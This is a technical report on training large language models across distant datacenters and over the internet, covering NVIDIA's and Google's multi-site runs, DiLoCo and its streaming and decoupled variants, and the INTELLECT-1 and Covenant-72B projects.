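The most detailed public test of synchronous training over a long distance comes from NVIDIA. In 2025 it trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. A signal took 21 ms to make the round trip, twice the minimum for that distance. The two sites together processed data at more than 96% of the speed of 3,072 GPUs in one datacenter. The GPUs ran at 49% of their theoretical maximum speed, compared with 51% at a single site.

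NVIDIA kept the traffic between the two cities low with a hierarchical all-reduce:

1. The GPUs at each site add up their gradients, so that each GPU ends up with the site's total for one slice.
2. The sites exchange these slices and add them together.
3. The GPUs at each site share the finished slices with each other.

The long link carried one combined gradient from each site instead of one from every replica. NVIDIA also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were still computing. The optimizer keeps extra values for each weight to help set the size of its updates, and each site stored a full set of these values so that they never had to cross the link.

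A 4% loss over 1,000 kilometers is strong evidence that delay is manageable. It is weaker evidence about bandwidth, because NVIDIA doesn't report the link's speed. The test was also tiny compared with Epoch AI's design, which has over a thousand times as many GPUs and a gradient more than 200 times as large. And NVIDIA sells the hardware and publishes the software, so it had reasons to choose favorable conditions. Still, the result was much better than earlier observers expected. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that the 43 ms round trip between the US coasts would be hard to overcome for standard synchronous training. That would be true if a step took a tenth of a second, but one such round trip adds less than 1% to a step of almost 5 seconds.

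Google has done this in production for years, probably over much shorter distances. Google's *Gemini*, the report on its 2023 models, says the company's network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training between datacenters. DCD's *Training Gemini* describes this as a step up from Google's previous model, PaLM 2, which it trained in a single facility. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the Gemini 2.5 family was also trained with synchronous data parallelism, over several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple datacenters.

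Google doesn't say how far apart these datacenters were. Epoch AI suspects that the run used two to four neighboring buildings. It estimates that they drew 20 to 200 MW in total, based on the probable amount of computing. Patel and colleagues describe three Google campuses around Omaha, roughly 15 miles (24 kilometers) from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 kilometers) away. Even the longest of these distances adds only 0.4 ms of delay.

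OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. A cluster can be a single building or a whole campus, so this alone is little evidence of how far apart the clusters were.

Google Cloud says its new Virgo Network can join 134,000 of the company's chips in one datacenter and more than a million across several sites into one training cluster, but it doesn't describe a training run that used a million chips. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman et al., 2026) reports that xAI is extending its Colossus 2 cluster to several nearby sites. So synchronous training across several sites is routine for at least one leading company, but the public evidence for distances of hundreds of kilometers is still mostly NVIDIA's test and calculations like Epoch AI's.

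### Why companies still prefer one campus

Synchronous training is fragile because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so a single chip running 10% slower than the rest slows the entire run by 10%. Patel and colleagues describe a run by the Chinese company ByteDance in which chips gradually slowed down, one after another, until the cluster fell from 40% to 30% of its theoretical maximum. If a single GPU out of 100,000 fails, all of them may have to go back to the last saved version of the model. These problems exist on a single campus too, but every additional site adds links that can also fail or slow down.

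Traffic from another site can also collide with local traffic. Scazzariello and colleagues simulated two sites with 32 GPUs each and a one-way delay of 5 ms. When 250 megabytes of gradient data arrived in the middle of a local exchange, the switch ran out of memory and dropped 91% of the packets. The local exchange ended after about 10 ms, but the sender had to resend most of the data over the long link. The transfer took 32.5 ms instead of 19.8 ms, and the other GPUs had to wait for it.

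The proposed remedy is to hold these packets in spare memory at the receiving site until the local traffic clears. In the simulations, this shortened complete training steps by up to about 5%. Epoch AI allows that much for all communication, so collisions could use up the entire allowance if engineers ignored them.

Building at several sites also means dealing with several sets of permits, regulators and construction crews, and the fiber between the sites may need permits in every state it crosses. Epoch AI adds that one campus is the safer choice if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites also works on a campus, but a new method that needs much more communication might only work on a campus.

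*GeoPipe* (2025), which tests an alternative to dedicated links on 64 Huawei chips in three datacenters, calls these links impractical because they would be expensive and underused. The links would indeed be underused in Epoch AI's design, carrying gradients for about 0.2 seconds out of every 5, but idle fiber is much cheaper than idle GPUs. The objection is more serious for organizations that rent a few hundred chips, since digging a trench for the fiber costs the same however many GPUs it connects.

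Companies look to multiple sites because it is hard to get enough electricity at one. In the United States, a request to connect 200 MW or more to the grid can take over 55 months. Utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and even the highest-capacity US transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Smaller sites can use existing capacity. Norris and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, found that the US grid could supply another 76 GW to datacenters that agreed to cut their power use for 22 hours a year.

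Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to split training runs that need more than 10 GW across several sites. Some developers are aiming for larger single sites. Crusoe says its Wyoming campus, planned at 1.8 GW, could eventually grow to 10 GW.

Scazzariello and colleagues, citing other research, think models like Claude Mythos already need more power and cooling than any area with a radius of 100 kilometers has. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's figures. Even a run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times his threshold, would need only about 200 MW for 100 days, and several existing sites have more power than that. A company might still want to combine sites to finish sooner, or because its other work takes up much of each site's capacity.

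### Limits inside a single cluster

Moving data can also limit training on a single campus. To complete a larger run in the same three months, a developer needs more GPUs, and each GPU then gets a smaller piece of every calculation. Multiplying two square tables with *d* numbers on each side takes about 2*d*³ arithmetic operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four. If the pieces get small enough, the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for data.

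Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that this would start to reduce compute utilization at around 10²⁸ operations for a three-month run on then-current hardware. At the growth rates of the time, the largest runs would have reached that size in about three years. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, and they considered it uncertain by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Past this point a developer could still build larger clusters and accept the waste, until latency sets a hard limit at about 10³¹ operations. Each training step needs at least two matrix multiplications per layer going forward through the network and two per layer going back to compute the gradient, so a model with 120 layers needs at least 480 in sequence. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication between chips, no step can be shorter than 4.3 ms. A model with 400 trillion parameters, trained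 on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 4 million tokens, needs 2 billion steps, which at that speed take about 100 days. More GPUs wouldn't shorten this time, because the steps have to happen one after another.

Estimates of the limit have since become less restrictive, mainly because of new research on batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly. Using Zhang and colleagues' formula, Epoch AI calculates that utilization starts to fall only at around 3 × 10³⁰ operations, about 100 times the original threshold. The 10 GW run, at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, is above the original threshold but well below the new one, so it needs large batches both to keep its GPUs busy within each site and to hide the exchanges between sites.

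Hardware has also become more favorable. In 2024, NVLink typically joined the eight GPUs in a server, and it now commonly joins 72 in a rack. The paper had already found that much faster links between servers could raise the threshold for trouble to around 10³⁰ operations. But latency has improved more slowly than any other important property of the hardware. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a hundredth of the computing in even the original estimate of that threshold.

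Distance would lower the hard limit on the size of a training run. An exchange around the 4,800-kilometer ring adds at least 24 ms to every step, which raises the minimum step time from 4.3 ms to about 28 ms. With the same small batches and three months of training, the largest possible model would have six to seven times fewer parameters. Because a smaller model also needs less text, the largest possible run would shrink by a factor of about 40, to roughly 5 × 10²⁹ operations, which is still ten times the size of Epoch AI's 10 GW run.

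## Training with rare exchanges: DiLoCo and its successors

Sites can use much slower links if their copies of a model train separately for many steps and merge only occasionally. The merged model differs from the one a single campus would have produced, and it may be worse. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method of this kind, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). They adapted it from federated averaging, a way to train a shared model on data that stays on people's own devices.

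### The algorithm

Each replica needs its own group of chips with a fast network between them. A group still has to be in one place, but the groups can be far from one another. Let θ (theta) stand for the shared weights after the latest merger, *M* for the number of replicas, and *H* for the number of steps each replica takes alone. One round works as follows:

1. All replicas start from the same weights, θ.
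2. Each replica takes *H* inner steps, which are ordinary training updates, on its own share of the data. Replica *m* ends up with the weights θ*ₘ*.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the old ones: *Δₘ = θ − θₘ*
4. The replicas exchange these differences and average them: *Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … ) ÷ M*
5. Every site updates the shared weights with an outer step: *new v = μ × old v + Δ*, and then *new θ = old θ − η × (Δ + μ × new v)*

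Step 5 uses Nesterov momentum. The momentum *v* is a sum of the average differences from all rounds, with older rounds counting for less, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next round. The outer learning rate, η, scales the whole update. Because each difference is old minus new, subtracting it moves the shared weights toward the replicas' new ones. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the update gives the plain average of the replicas, as in federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly and that Nesterov momentum gave the best results of the methods they tried.

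For example, two replicas might start with a single weight of 2.4, with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4. After its inner steps, the first replica has 2.50 and the second has 2.38. Subtracting these from the starting weight gives −0.10 and +0.02, which average −0.04. There is no momentum yet, so *v* becomes −0.04. The new weight is 2.4 + 0.4 × (0.04 + 0.036) = 2.430, compared with 2.44 from plain averaging.

Both replicas start the next round at 2.430. If they again move by an average of 0.04, *v* becomes −0.076 and the outer step is 0.4 × (0.04 + 0.068) = 0.043, which gives 2.474. This outer step is over 40% longer than the first because the replicas moved in the same direction in both rounds. If every later round repeated this average movement, the outer steps would approach 0.16, four times the movement itself. If the direction kept reversing, the momentum would mostly cancel.

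Only step 4 uses the links between sites. It sends about as much data as one exchange of gradients, but only once every *H* steps. With 500 inner steps of ten seconds each, the replicas would train for about 83 minutes between exchanges.

### Why replicas drift apart and can still merge

A gradient depends on the current weights as well as the data. Once two replicas have taken different first steps, they compute their next gradients at different weights, and the gap between them can widen with every step. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), more inner steps make the replicas diverge further, so their average is less like the update that synchronized training would have produced.

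Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* that some of the discrepancy appears on the first step. DiLoCo's inner steps use AdamW, a common optimizer that scales each weight's change according to the size of its recent gradients. An extreme version would always move a weight by 0.01 and take only the direction from the gradient. If one replica's gradient for a weight is 0.9 and the other's is −0.1, synchronous training averages them to 0.4 and moves the weight by 0.01. If the replicas update separately, they move it by 0.01 in opposite directions, and the average change is zero.

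Merging still works because the replicas start each round from the same weights and stay fairly close together. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that the replicas' overall changes were almost at right angles to each other. One would expect this if each change had a small part that reflects what all the data have in common and a much larger part specific to the replica's own data. Averaging the changes from eight replicas shrinks the specific parts to about 35% of their length (1 ÷ √8), since they point in unrelated directions, but leaves the common part at full size. Momentum then adds up the common parts over many rounds.

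The replicas don't need similar data. In most of the 2023 experiments, the researchers sorted the dataset into clusters and trained each replica on a different kind of text. The final model was about as good as when they divided the text at random. This fits Hinton's picture of copies that study different datasets and pool what they learn.

### The 2023 result

The main experiment used eight replicas of a model with 150 million parameters. After ordinary training for 24,000 steps, the replicas completed 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. The table compares the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better:

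| Method | Time | Computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Batch eight times as large, exchange at every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas, exchange every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat synchronous training with the same time and compute while communicating 500 times less. Results worsened only slowly as exchanges became rarer. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when exchanges happened every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

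However, adding replicas beyond eight helped little in these tests. Each replica did the same amount of work, so 64 replicas used eight times as much computing as eight, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 400 million parameters, and eight replicas did less well in later comparisons with more carefully tuned synchronous training.

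### Streaming DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo method cuts total traffic far more than it cuts the bandwidth the sites need. In simulations by Charles, Teston and colleagues (*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, 2025), a model like DeepSeek-V3 needed 687 Gb/s to keep its chips busy 95% of the time with an exchange at every step, and 72 Gb/s with one every 100 steps. The hundredfold cut in traffic reduced the required bandwidth less than tenfold because DiLoCo stops computation while the replicas exchange the whole model, whereas synchronous training can send the gradient of one layer while the chips compute the next.

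Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes to DiLoCo in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. The replicas exchange the model in fragments of a few layers each, on a staggered schedule. They keep training while a fragment is in transit, and they send each number in 4 bits.

Suppose two sites train the 70-billion-parameter model with ten-second steps, 100 inner steps per round, and a 1 Gb/s link between them. Each round takes 1,000 seconds of computing. If the sites divide the model's 80 layers into 20 fragments, the changes have these effects:

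| Version | Each site sends per round | Largest single transfer | Waiting per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 16-bit numbers | 140 GB | 140 GB | 1,120 seconds |
| With fragments | 140 GB | 7 GB | 1,120 seconds, in 20 pauses |
| With fragments and overlap | 140 GB | 7 GB | 120 seconds |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 35 GB | 1.75 GB | None |

Synchronizing the model in fragments lowers peak traffic but not total traffic. Overlapping communication with computation changes neither, but it reduces waiting. Sending 4-bit numbers lowers both peak and total traffic.

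Overlap means that a merged fragment arrives a few steps late, after the replica has already changed its own version. The replica can then average the two versions. Overlap also makes the method tolerant of delay, because a fragment has several seconds to arrive and crossing the Pacific takes only 50 milliseconds.

The 4-bit format has one bit for the sign and three for the size, which can only be a power of two. The receiving replicas add the numbers at full precision so that rounding errors don't build up. In Google's later tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.09%, while sending 2 bits raised it by 32%.

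In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while synchronous training needed 100 to 300 Gb/s. The required bandwidth hardly grew with model size because larger models also take longer per step. In actual training runs with two replicas and up to 4 billion parameters, the models were about as good as synchronously trained ones.

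### How loss changes with the number of replicas

Charles and colleagues wanted to know whether DiLoCo would still work for much larger models. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with one, two, four or eight replicas and an exchange every 30 steps. For each combination they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then used the resulting trends to choose the settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary data-parallel training:

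| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More replicas generally increase the loss, but less so in larger models. DiLoCo with a single replica exchanges nothing, yet it beats ordinary training at every model size, so the outer step must be useful in itself. With two replicas, this benefit outweighs the harm from the replicas drifting apart when the model has at least 2.4 billion parameters.

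The trend is less clear for four replicas. Their disadvantage shrank steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters and then stayed between 0.2% and 0.3%. Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, using the models up to 2.4 billion parameters. According to these curves, two replicas should match ordinary training at about 2.5 billion parameters, four at about 4 billion and eight at about 10 billion. The prediction was right for two replicas, but four were still 0.3% behind at 10 billion parameters. Better settings for that model might have closed the gap.

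DiLoCo also works well with larger batches. According to the fitted trend, the best batch for eight replicas is about twice as large as for one, so training takes about half as many steps. This can make DiLoCo faster even on a network with plenty of bandwidth.

The evidence on how rarely large models can exchange updates during training is mixed. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer intervals did less harm to larger models. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), however, an interval of 1,000 steps had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Perhaps larger models tolerate longer intervals better only up to some limit. Charles and colleagues also adjusted the outer learning rate for each interval, which may have reduced the harm.

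### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all replicas to keep the same pace, so a broken or slow machine at one site can hold up every other site. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind and Google Research presented in April 2026, removes this requirement. Its replicas, which Google calls learners, train independently and exchange weights with a central program called the syncer. The syncer runs on CPUs, keeps the shared weights and takes the outer steps.

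Google divided each model into 24 fragments and exchanged each of them every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. The syncer handles it as follows:

1. It waits until a minimum number of replicas, the quorum, have reported how many steps and tokens they have completed. Google usually set the quorum to one.
2. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that slower replicas can join.
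3. It collects the fragment from the replicas that have reported, combines their changes and takes an outer step.
4. It sends the merged fragment to the replicas, which overwrite their own versions and continue training. They never stop to wait for it.

The extra wait in the second step is called the grace window. A merged fragment is due two training steps after the exchange begins. If each training step takes one second, and gathering the quorum and sending the data take 1.2 seconds, the syncer can spend most of the remaining 0.8 seconds waiting for more replicas.

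The syncer weights each replica in the average by the number of tokens it has processed since its last update, multiplied by its number of tokens per step. A replica that processed 2 million tokens in two steps therefore gets twice the weight of one that processed 1 million in one step. It gets four times the weight of one that needed two steps to process 1 million because some of its chips had failed.

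With ordinary averaging, the averaged change gets shorter as more replicas join, because the replicas' changes are nearly at right angles to one another. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions of the changes separately for most of the model. With 16 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score from 28.2% to 33.6% on image tests and from 52.7% to 54.5% on text tests.

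The grace window turned out to be essential when Google combined two generations of its TPU chips in one run. The slowest replicas were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of variation on purpose. Goodput in this table is the share of the available computing time that went into useful training:

| Quorum out of 8 replicas | Grace window | Goodput | Text tests | Image tests |
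|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| 1 | No | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Without the window, the syncer often merged the work of only one replica at a time, and the model was much worse.

### Consistency against availability

Google's researchers explain Decoupled DiLoCo by analogy with the CAP theorem, which describes a trade-off between consistency and availability. In their analogy, consistency means that every chip has the same weights, availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that it continues when the network is slow or unreliable. Synchronous training puts consistency first and stops when something breaks. Decoupled DiLoCo gives up consistency, so its replicas have slightly different weights during training.

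This trade-off makes sense because the replicas can merge their weight changes later. A replica that misses a few exchanges catches up as new fragments arrive. After a longer failure, it copies the weights and AdamW's stored values from a healthy replica while the others keep training.

To test this, Google simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that is a failure every 26 seconds. Eight replicas achieved a goodput of 88%. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares this with 27% for conventional training, but that figure is for a system that can't continue with fewer chips after a failure. The fairer comparison is with Google's existing synchronous system that can, which reached 58% in the simulation.

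### Bandwidth and quality

The announcement also reports that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth to connect eight datacenters, compared with 198 Gb/s for data-parallel training. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, 95% compute utilization and, for Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers. One fragment of this model takes up 0.83 gigabits (5 billion × 4 bits ÷ 24), so 0.84 Gb/s is enough to send about one fragment per second. With 16-bit numbers, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gb/s.

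Larger models need more bandwidth, but not enough to rule out training over long distances. By the same arithmetic, a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps would need around 17 Gb/s. The 72-trillion-parameter model in the 10 GW design, with 4.8-second steps, would need about 2.5 Tb/s, or 5% of the capacity of one of Meta's fiber pairs. Synchronous training would use a 6 Pb/s network.

Google also tested Decoupled DiLoCo over real distances. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training ran more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronous training over the same links, though the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning to train synchronously at scale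 would reserve more bandwidth. The more informative result is that training ran at about the same speed as with all eight replicas in one datacenter.

On quality, Douillard reports an average benchmark score of 64.1%, against 64.4% for data-parallel training. The difference is small, and the averages in the paper for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens are almost the same. In a second set of runs, Google compared three model sizes, each with eight replicas and much less training text:

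| Parameters | Text, data-parallel | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, data-parallel | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1% | 54.4% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| 5 billion | 62.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 9 billion | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |

The text scores support Google's conclusion that the two methods are equally good. Decoupled DiLoCo's image scores are slightly worse at all three sizes and lower in 18 of the 21 individual comparisons, so the gap is probably more than noise. Longer training seems to help. When Google trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion, Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher on images, at 52.1% against 50.6%.

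Decoupled DiLoCo can also use chips that are only available some of the time. In one test, Google started with four replicas and at times added twelve more, as if other datacenters had spare capacity at night. This cut the training time by 38% with no clear loss of quality, compared with a 20% cut for data-parallel training. When Google added only one replica, Decoupled DiLoCo took 10% less time than with no added replicas, while data-parallel training took 7% longer because of the time spent bringing in the new chips.

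### How much do extra replicas cost?

Epoch AI is less optimistic than Google about the effect of adding replicas. It interprets the results of Charles and colleagues to mean that training with eight replicas instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computing power to produce an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the requirement by 1.5 again, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computing power as one. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

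The estimate is a reasonable reading of the paper. The simplest formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results is

*loss = 19.226 × parameters^−0.0985 × replicas^0.0116*

To make up for having *M* replicas, the model has to grow by a factor of *M*^0.118, where 0.118 is the ratio of the two exponents. The training text grows in proportion, so the computing grows by the square of that factor, *M*^0.236. Eight replicas therefore need 1.6 times as much computing and 10,000 need 8.8 times as much, even worse than Epoch AI's numbers.

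But the formula assumes that replicas carry the same percentage penalty at every model size, whereas the measured penalty shrinks as models grow. To reach the same loss as data-parallel training, eight replicas need about 2.2 times as much computing at 35 million parameters, 1.4 times at 550 million and 1.25 times at 2.4 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted losses more accurately with a formula in which the effect of replicas depends on model size. So a factor of 1.5 is probably too high for eight replicas of a large model.

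Google's benchmark scores support the same conclusion, although they are a less precise measure than loss. Between its 5- and 9-billion-parameter models, computing increased 3.5-fold and the average text score rose by 5.3 points. At that rate, a penalty of 1.5 would lower the text score by about 1.7 points and the image score by about 2.2. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.2 points higher on text and 0.9 points lower on images. Only the 5-billion-parameter model's image score, which was 2.1 points lower, suggests a penalty of that size. Google's version also combines the replicas' changes differently from the one Charles and colleagues tested, so it may simply be better.

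Epoch AI's concern is better founded for larger numbers of replicas. Google's 2-billion-parameter model scored 37.6% on images with eight replicas and 33.6% with 16, while its text score stayed the same. In an October 2026 paper, Belilovsky and colleagues used up to 96 replicas and describe it as well established that performance declines with each added replica when total training stays fixed. This is partly because each replica gets a smaller share of every batch, which makes its gradients noisier.

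They also reduced the decline by using optimizers that spread the random part of a replica's changes more evenly over all directions, so that no single direction accumulates much noise. With two of these, SOAP and SPlus, the decline at 96 replicas was up to 6% smaller than with existing methods. With every optimizer they tried, DiLoCo-style training came closer to data-parallel training as the models and the amount of data grew.

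These results do not show what would happen with frontier models. The comparisons by Charles and colleagues and by Google stop at about 10 billion parameters, and much of the more recent research uses smaller models. *AutoLoCo* (September 2026), a paper on choosing when replicas should exchange, pre-trained a model with 215 million parameters and fine-tuned one with 8 billion. The estimate for 10,000 replicas is even more speculative, because it extrapolates to a hundred times the largest number Belilovsky and colleagues tried.

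A company training at its own datacenters would need dozens of replicas at most, but even a small increase in computing would be expensive. In the 10 GW design, synchronous training would add at most 5% to the training time and about 1% to the cost of the buildings and racks. With one replica at each of the 23 sites, DiLoCo would be cheaper only if it needed less than about 6% more computing. Epoch AI's rule implies that it would need 1.8 times as much, though the true figure for such a large model could be far lower. A company that can build the network has little reason to take that risk unless it can't wait for the fiber or loses a lot of time to hardware failures.

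The company could also use fewer replicas than sites, because one replica can extend over several neighboring sites that train synchronously. Only the longest links would then be limited to rare exchanges. Two such groups of sites on different continents would make just two replicas, and Charles and colleagues found no loss of quality from two replicas in any model with at least 2.4 billion parameters.

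## Models trained over the ordinary internet

Several groups without fiber of their own have trained language models over ordinary internet connections. Their contributors are often strangers who lend machines for a while, so the software has to cope with computers that disappear as well as with slow links. The largest such projects are pretraining runs, in which a model learns from scratch to predict text. (The reinforcement learning that follows is easier to spread over the internet.)

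### INTELLECT-1 on three continents

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) described training a model with 1.1 billion parameters across continents. Later that year, in November, the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day training run on a trillion tokens. Thirty companies and individuals lent servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Up to 14 servers worked at once, in up to eight datacenters across North America, Europe and Asia.

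Each server had a full replica of the model and trained it with DiLoCo. Each server took 100 inner steps on its own, over about 38 minutes, and then exchanged weight changes with the others over links of 500 Mb/s to 4 Gb/s. The servers rounded each change to one of 256 levels, which reduced it from 32 bits to 8. Together, the infrequent exchanges and the rounding cut traffic by a factor of 400.

Published accounts of how long an exchange took range from 7 to 10 minutes. The measured median, with servers on all three continents, was 469 seconds, or 7.8 minutes:

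| Location of the servers | Median exchange | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Bandwidth contributed more to this difference than the speed of light, which explains very little of it. In a ring all-reduce with 14 servers, data makes 26 hops, which adds less than three seconds even if every hop goes halfway around the world. Each server had to send about 150 gigabits, so an exchange of 469 seconds implies an average of 0.3 Gb/s, compared with 1.4 Gb/s for the same amount of data within the United States.

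A ring is only as fast as its slowest link, and some links slowed suddenly for no apparent reason. Prime Intellect's software therefore kept measuring the connections and rearranged the ring to avoid the worst ones. Jaghouar and colleagues also found that their private-network software was a bottleneck, especially between continents. Better software and connections could presumably have removed much of the slowdown caused by distance.

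Even so, conventional synchronous training would have been impractical for the run. At the same link speeds, exchanging 32-bit gradients would have taken about 31 minutes after every 23 seconds of computing, so utilization would have been about 1%.

The software removed a server from the group if it sent no signal for six seconds. Losing one or two servers did little harm, but when 4 of 12 dropped out at once, the team went back to an earlier saved version of the model. A new server needed 30 to 60 minutes to download the current model, and the other servers waited for it so that all of them would continue from the same point.

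The finished model, INTELLECT-1, was weak even for 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, it scored 37.5%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from early 2023 trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and LLaMA-7B scored 78.2%. The models were trained on different text, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the infrequent exchanges harmed INTELLECT-1.

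### Sending only the largest changes

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026, is about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1. At 32 bits per number, a full set of its weight changes would take up 288 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues reduced this to about 2 gigabytes with SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo in which each replica sends only its largest changes. One round works as follows:

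1. Each replica takes 30 inner steps and calculates how far every weight has moved.
2. It adds 95% of the remainder, the changes left over from earlier rounds.
3. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the 64 largest in each block, ignoring their signs.
4. It rounds these to 2 bits each and sends them. Everything it didn't send, including the rounding errors, becomes the new remainder.
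5. Every replica downloads the others' messages and moves its weights by the average.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

*total = change + 0.95 × old remainder*

*message = the largest entries of total, rounded to 2 bits*

*new remainder = total − message*

Suppose a weight moves by 0.03 every round, and a number must exceed 0.10 to make the top 64 in its block. The replica sends nothing for this weight in the first round. It carries the remainder forward, less 5% each round, so the total reaches 0.059 in the second round, 0.086 in the third and 0.111 in the fourth, when the replica sends it. Steady movements therefore get through after a delay, while random back-and-forth movements mostly cancel out. Very slow movements never get through because of the 5% loss. At 0.004 per round, the total would level off at 0.08, below the 0.10 needed.

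At 32 bits per number, a block of 4,096 numbers takes 131,072 bits. A replica sends 64 numbers per block, each with 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position. That comes to 896 bits, which is 146 times smaller than the 32-bit block and 73 times smaller than a 16-bit one. Because replicas exchange updates only once every 30 steps, total uploads are about 4,400 times smaller than if each replica uploaded a 32-bit gradient at every step.

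Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, a utilization of 94.5%, on connections limited to 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. The reported communication time is inconsistent with those speeds. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 Mb/s takes 143 seconds, and downloading 19 such messages at 500 Mb/s takes ten minutes. Together, these transfers would lower the utilization to about 62%.

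The reported time does roughly fit connections eight times as fast. Perhaps the limits were really in megabytes per second, or applied to each of a server's eight GPUs. A server would then have had 4 Gb/s down and 0.9 Gb/s up, and each GPU's share of the uplink would have been 110 Mb/s instead of 14 Mb/s. Even 110 Mb/s is about 65,000 times less than a Blackwell GPU can send over NVLink, so the run would still be a good demonstration of training over slow links, but not over home connections.

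SparseLoCo also becomes less efficient as more replicas join, because each one downloads every other replica's message. That is 37 gigabytes per round with 20 replicas, and it would be 590 gigabytes with 300, slightly more than each replica would download in an uncompressed ring all-reduce. A ring avoids this growth by adding up the numbers along the way, but SparseLoCo's replicas pick different positions, so the sums would soon include values at many more positions and lose most of the compression.

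Anybody with eight B200s could join the run without permission. A bad or malicious set of weight changes could damage everyone's model, so a checking program tested whether submissions improved the model's predictions. It also compared the improvement on each participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, to catch participants who copied from others. On average, 24 replicas submitted changes in each round and the program accepted 17, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

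Covenant-72B did about as well as older models trained in single datacenters. It averaged 69.6% on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 69.3% for LLM360's K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from 2024, and 71.3% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Compared with Covenant-72B, K2 took about 15% more compute to train and LLaMA-2-70B about 75% more. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

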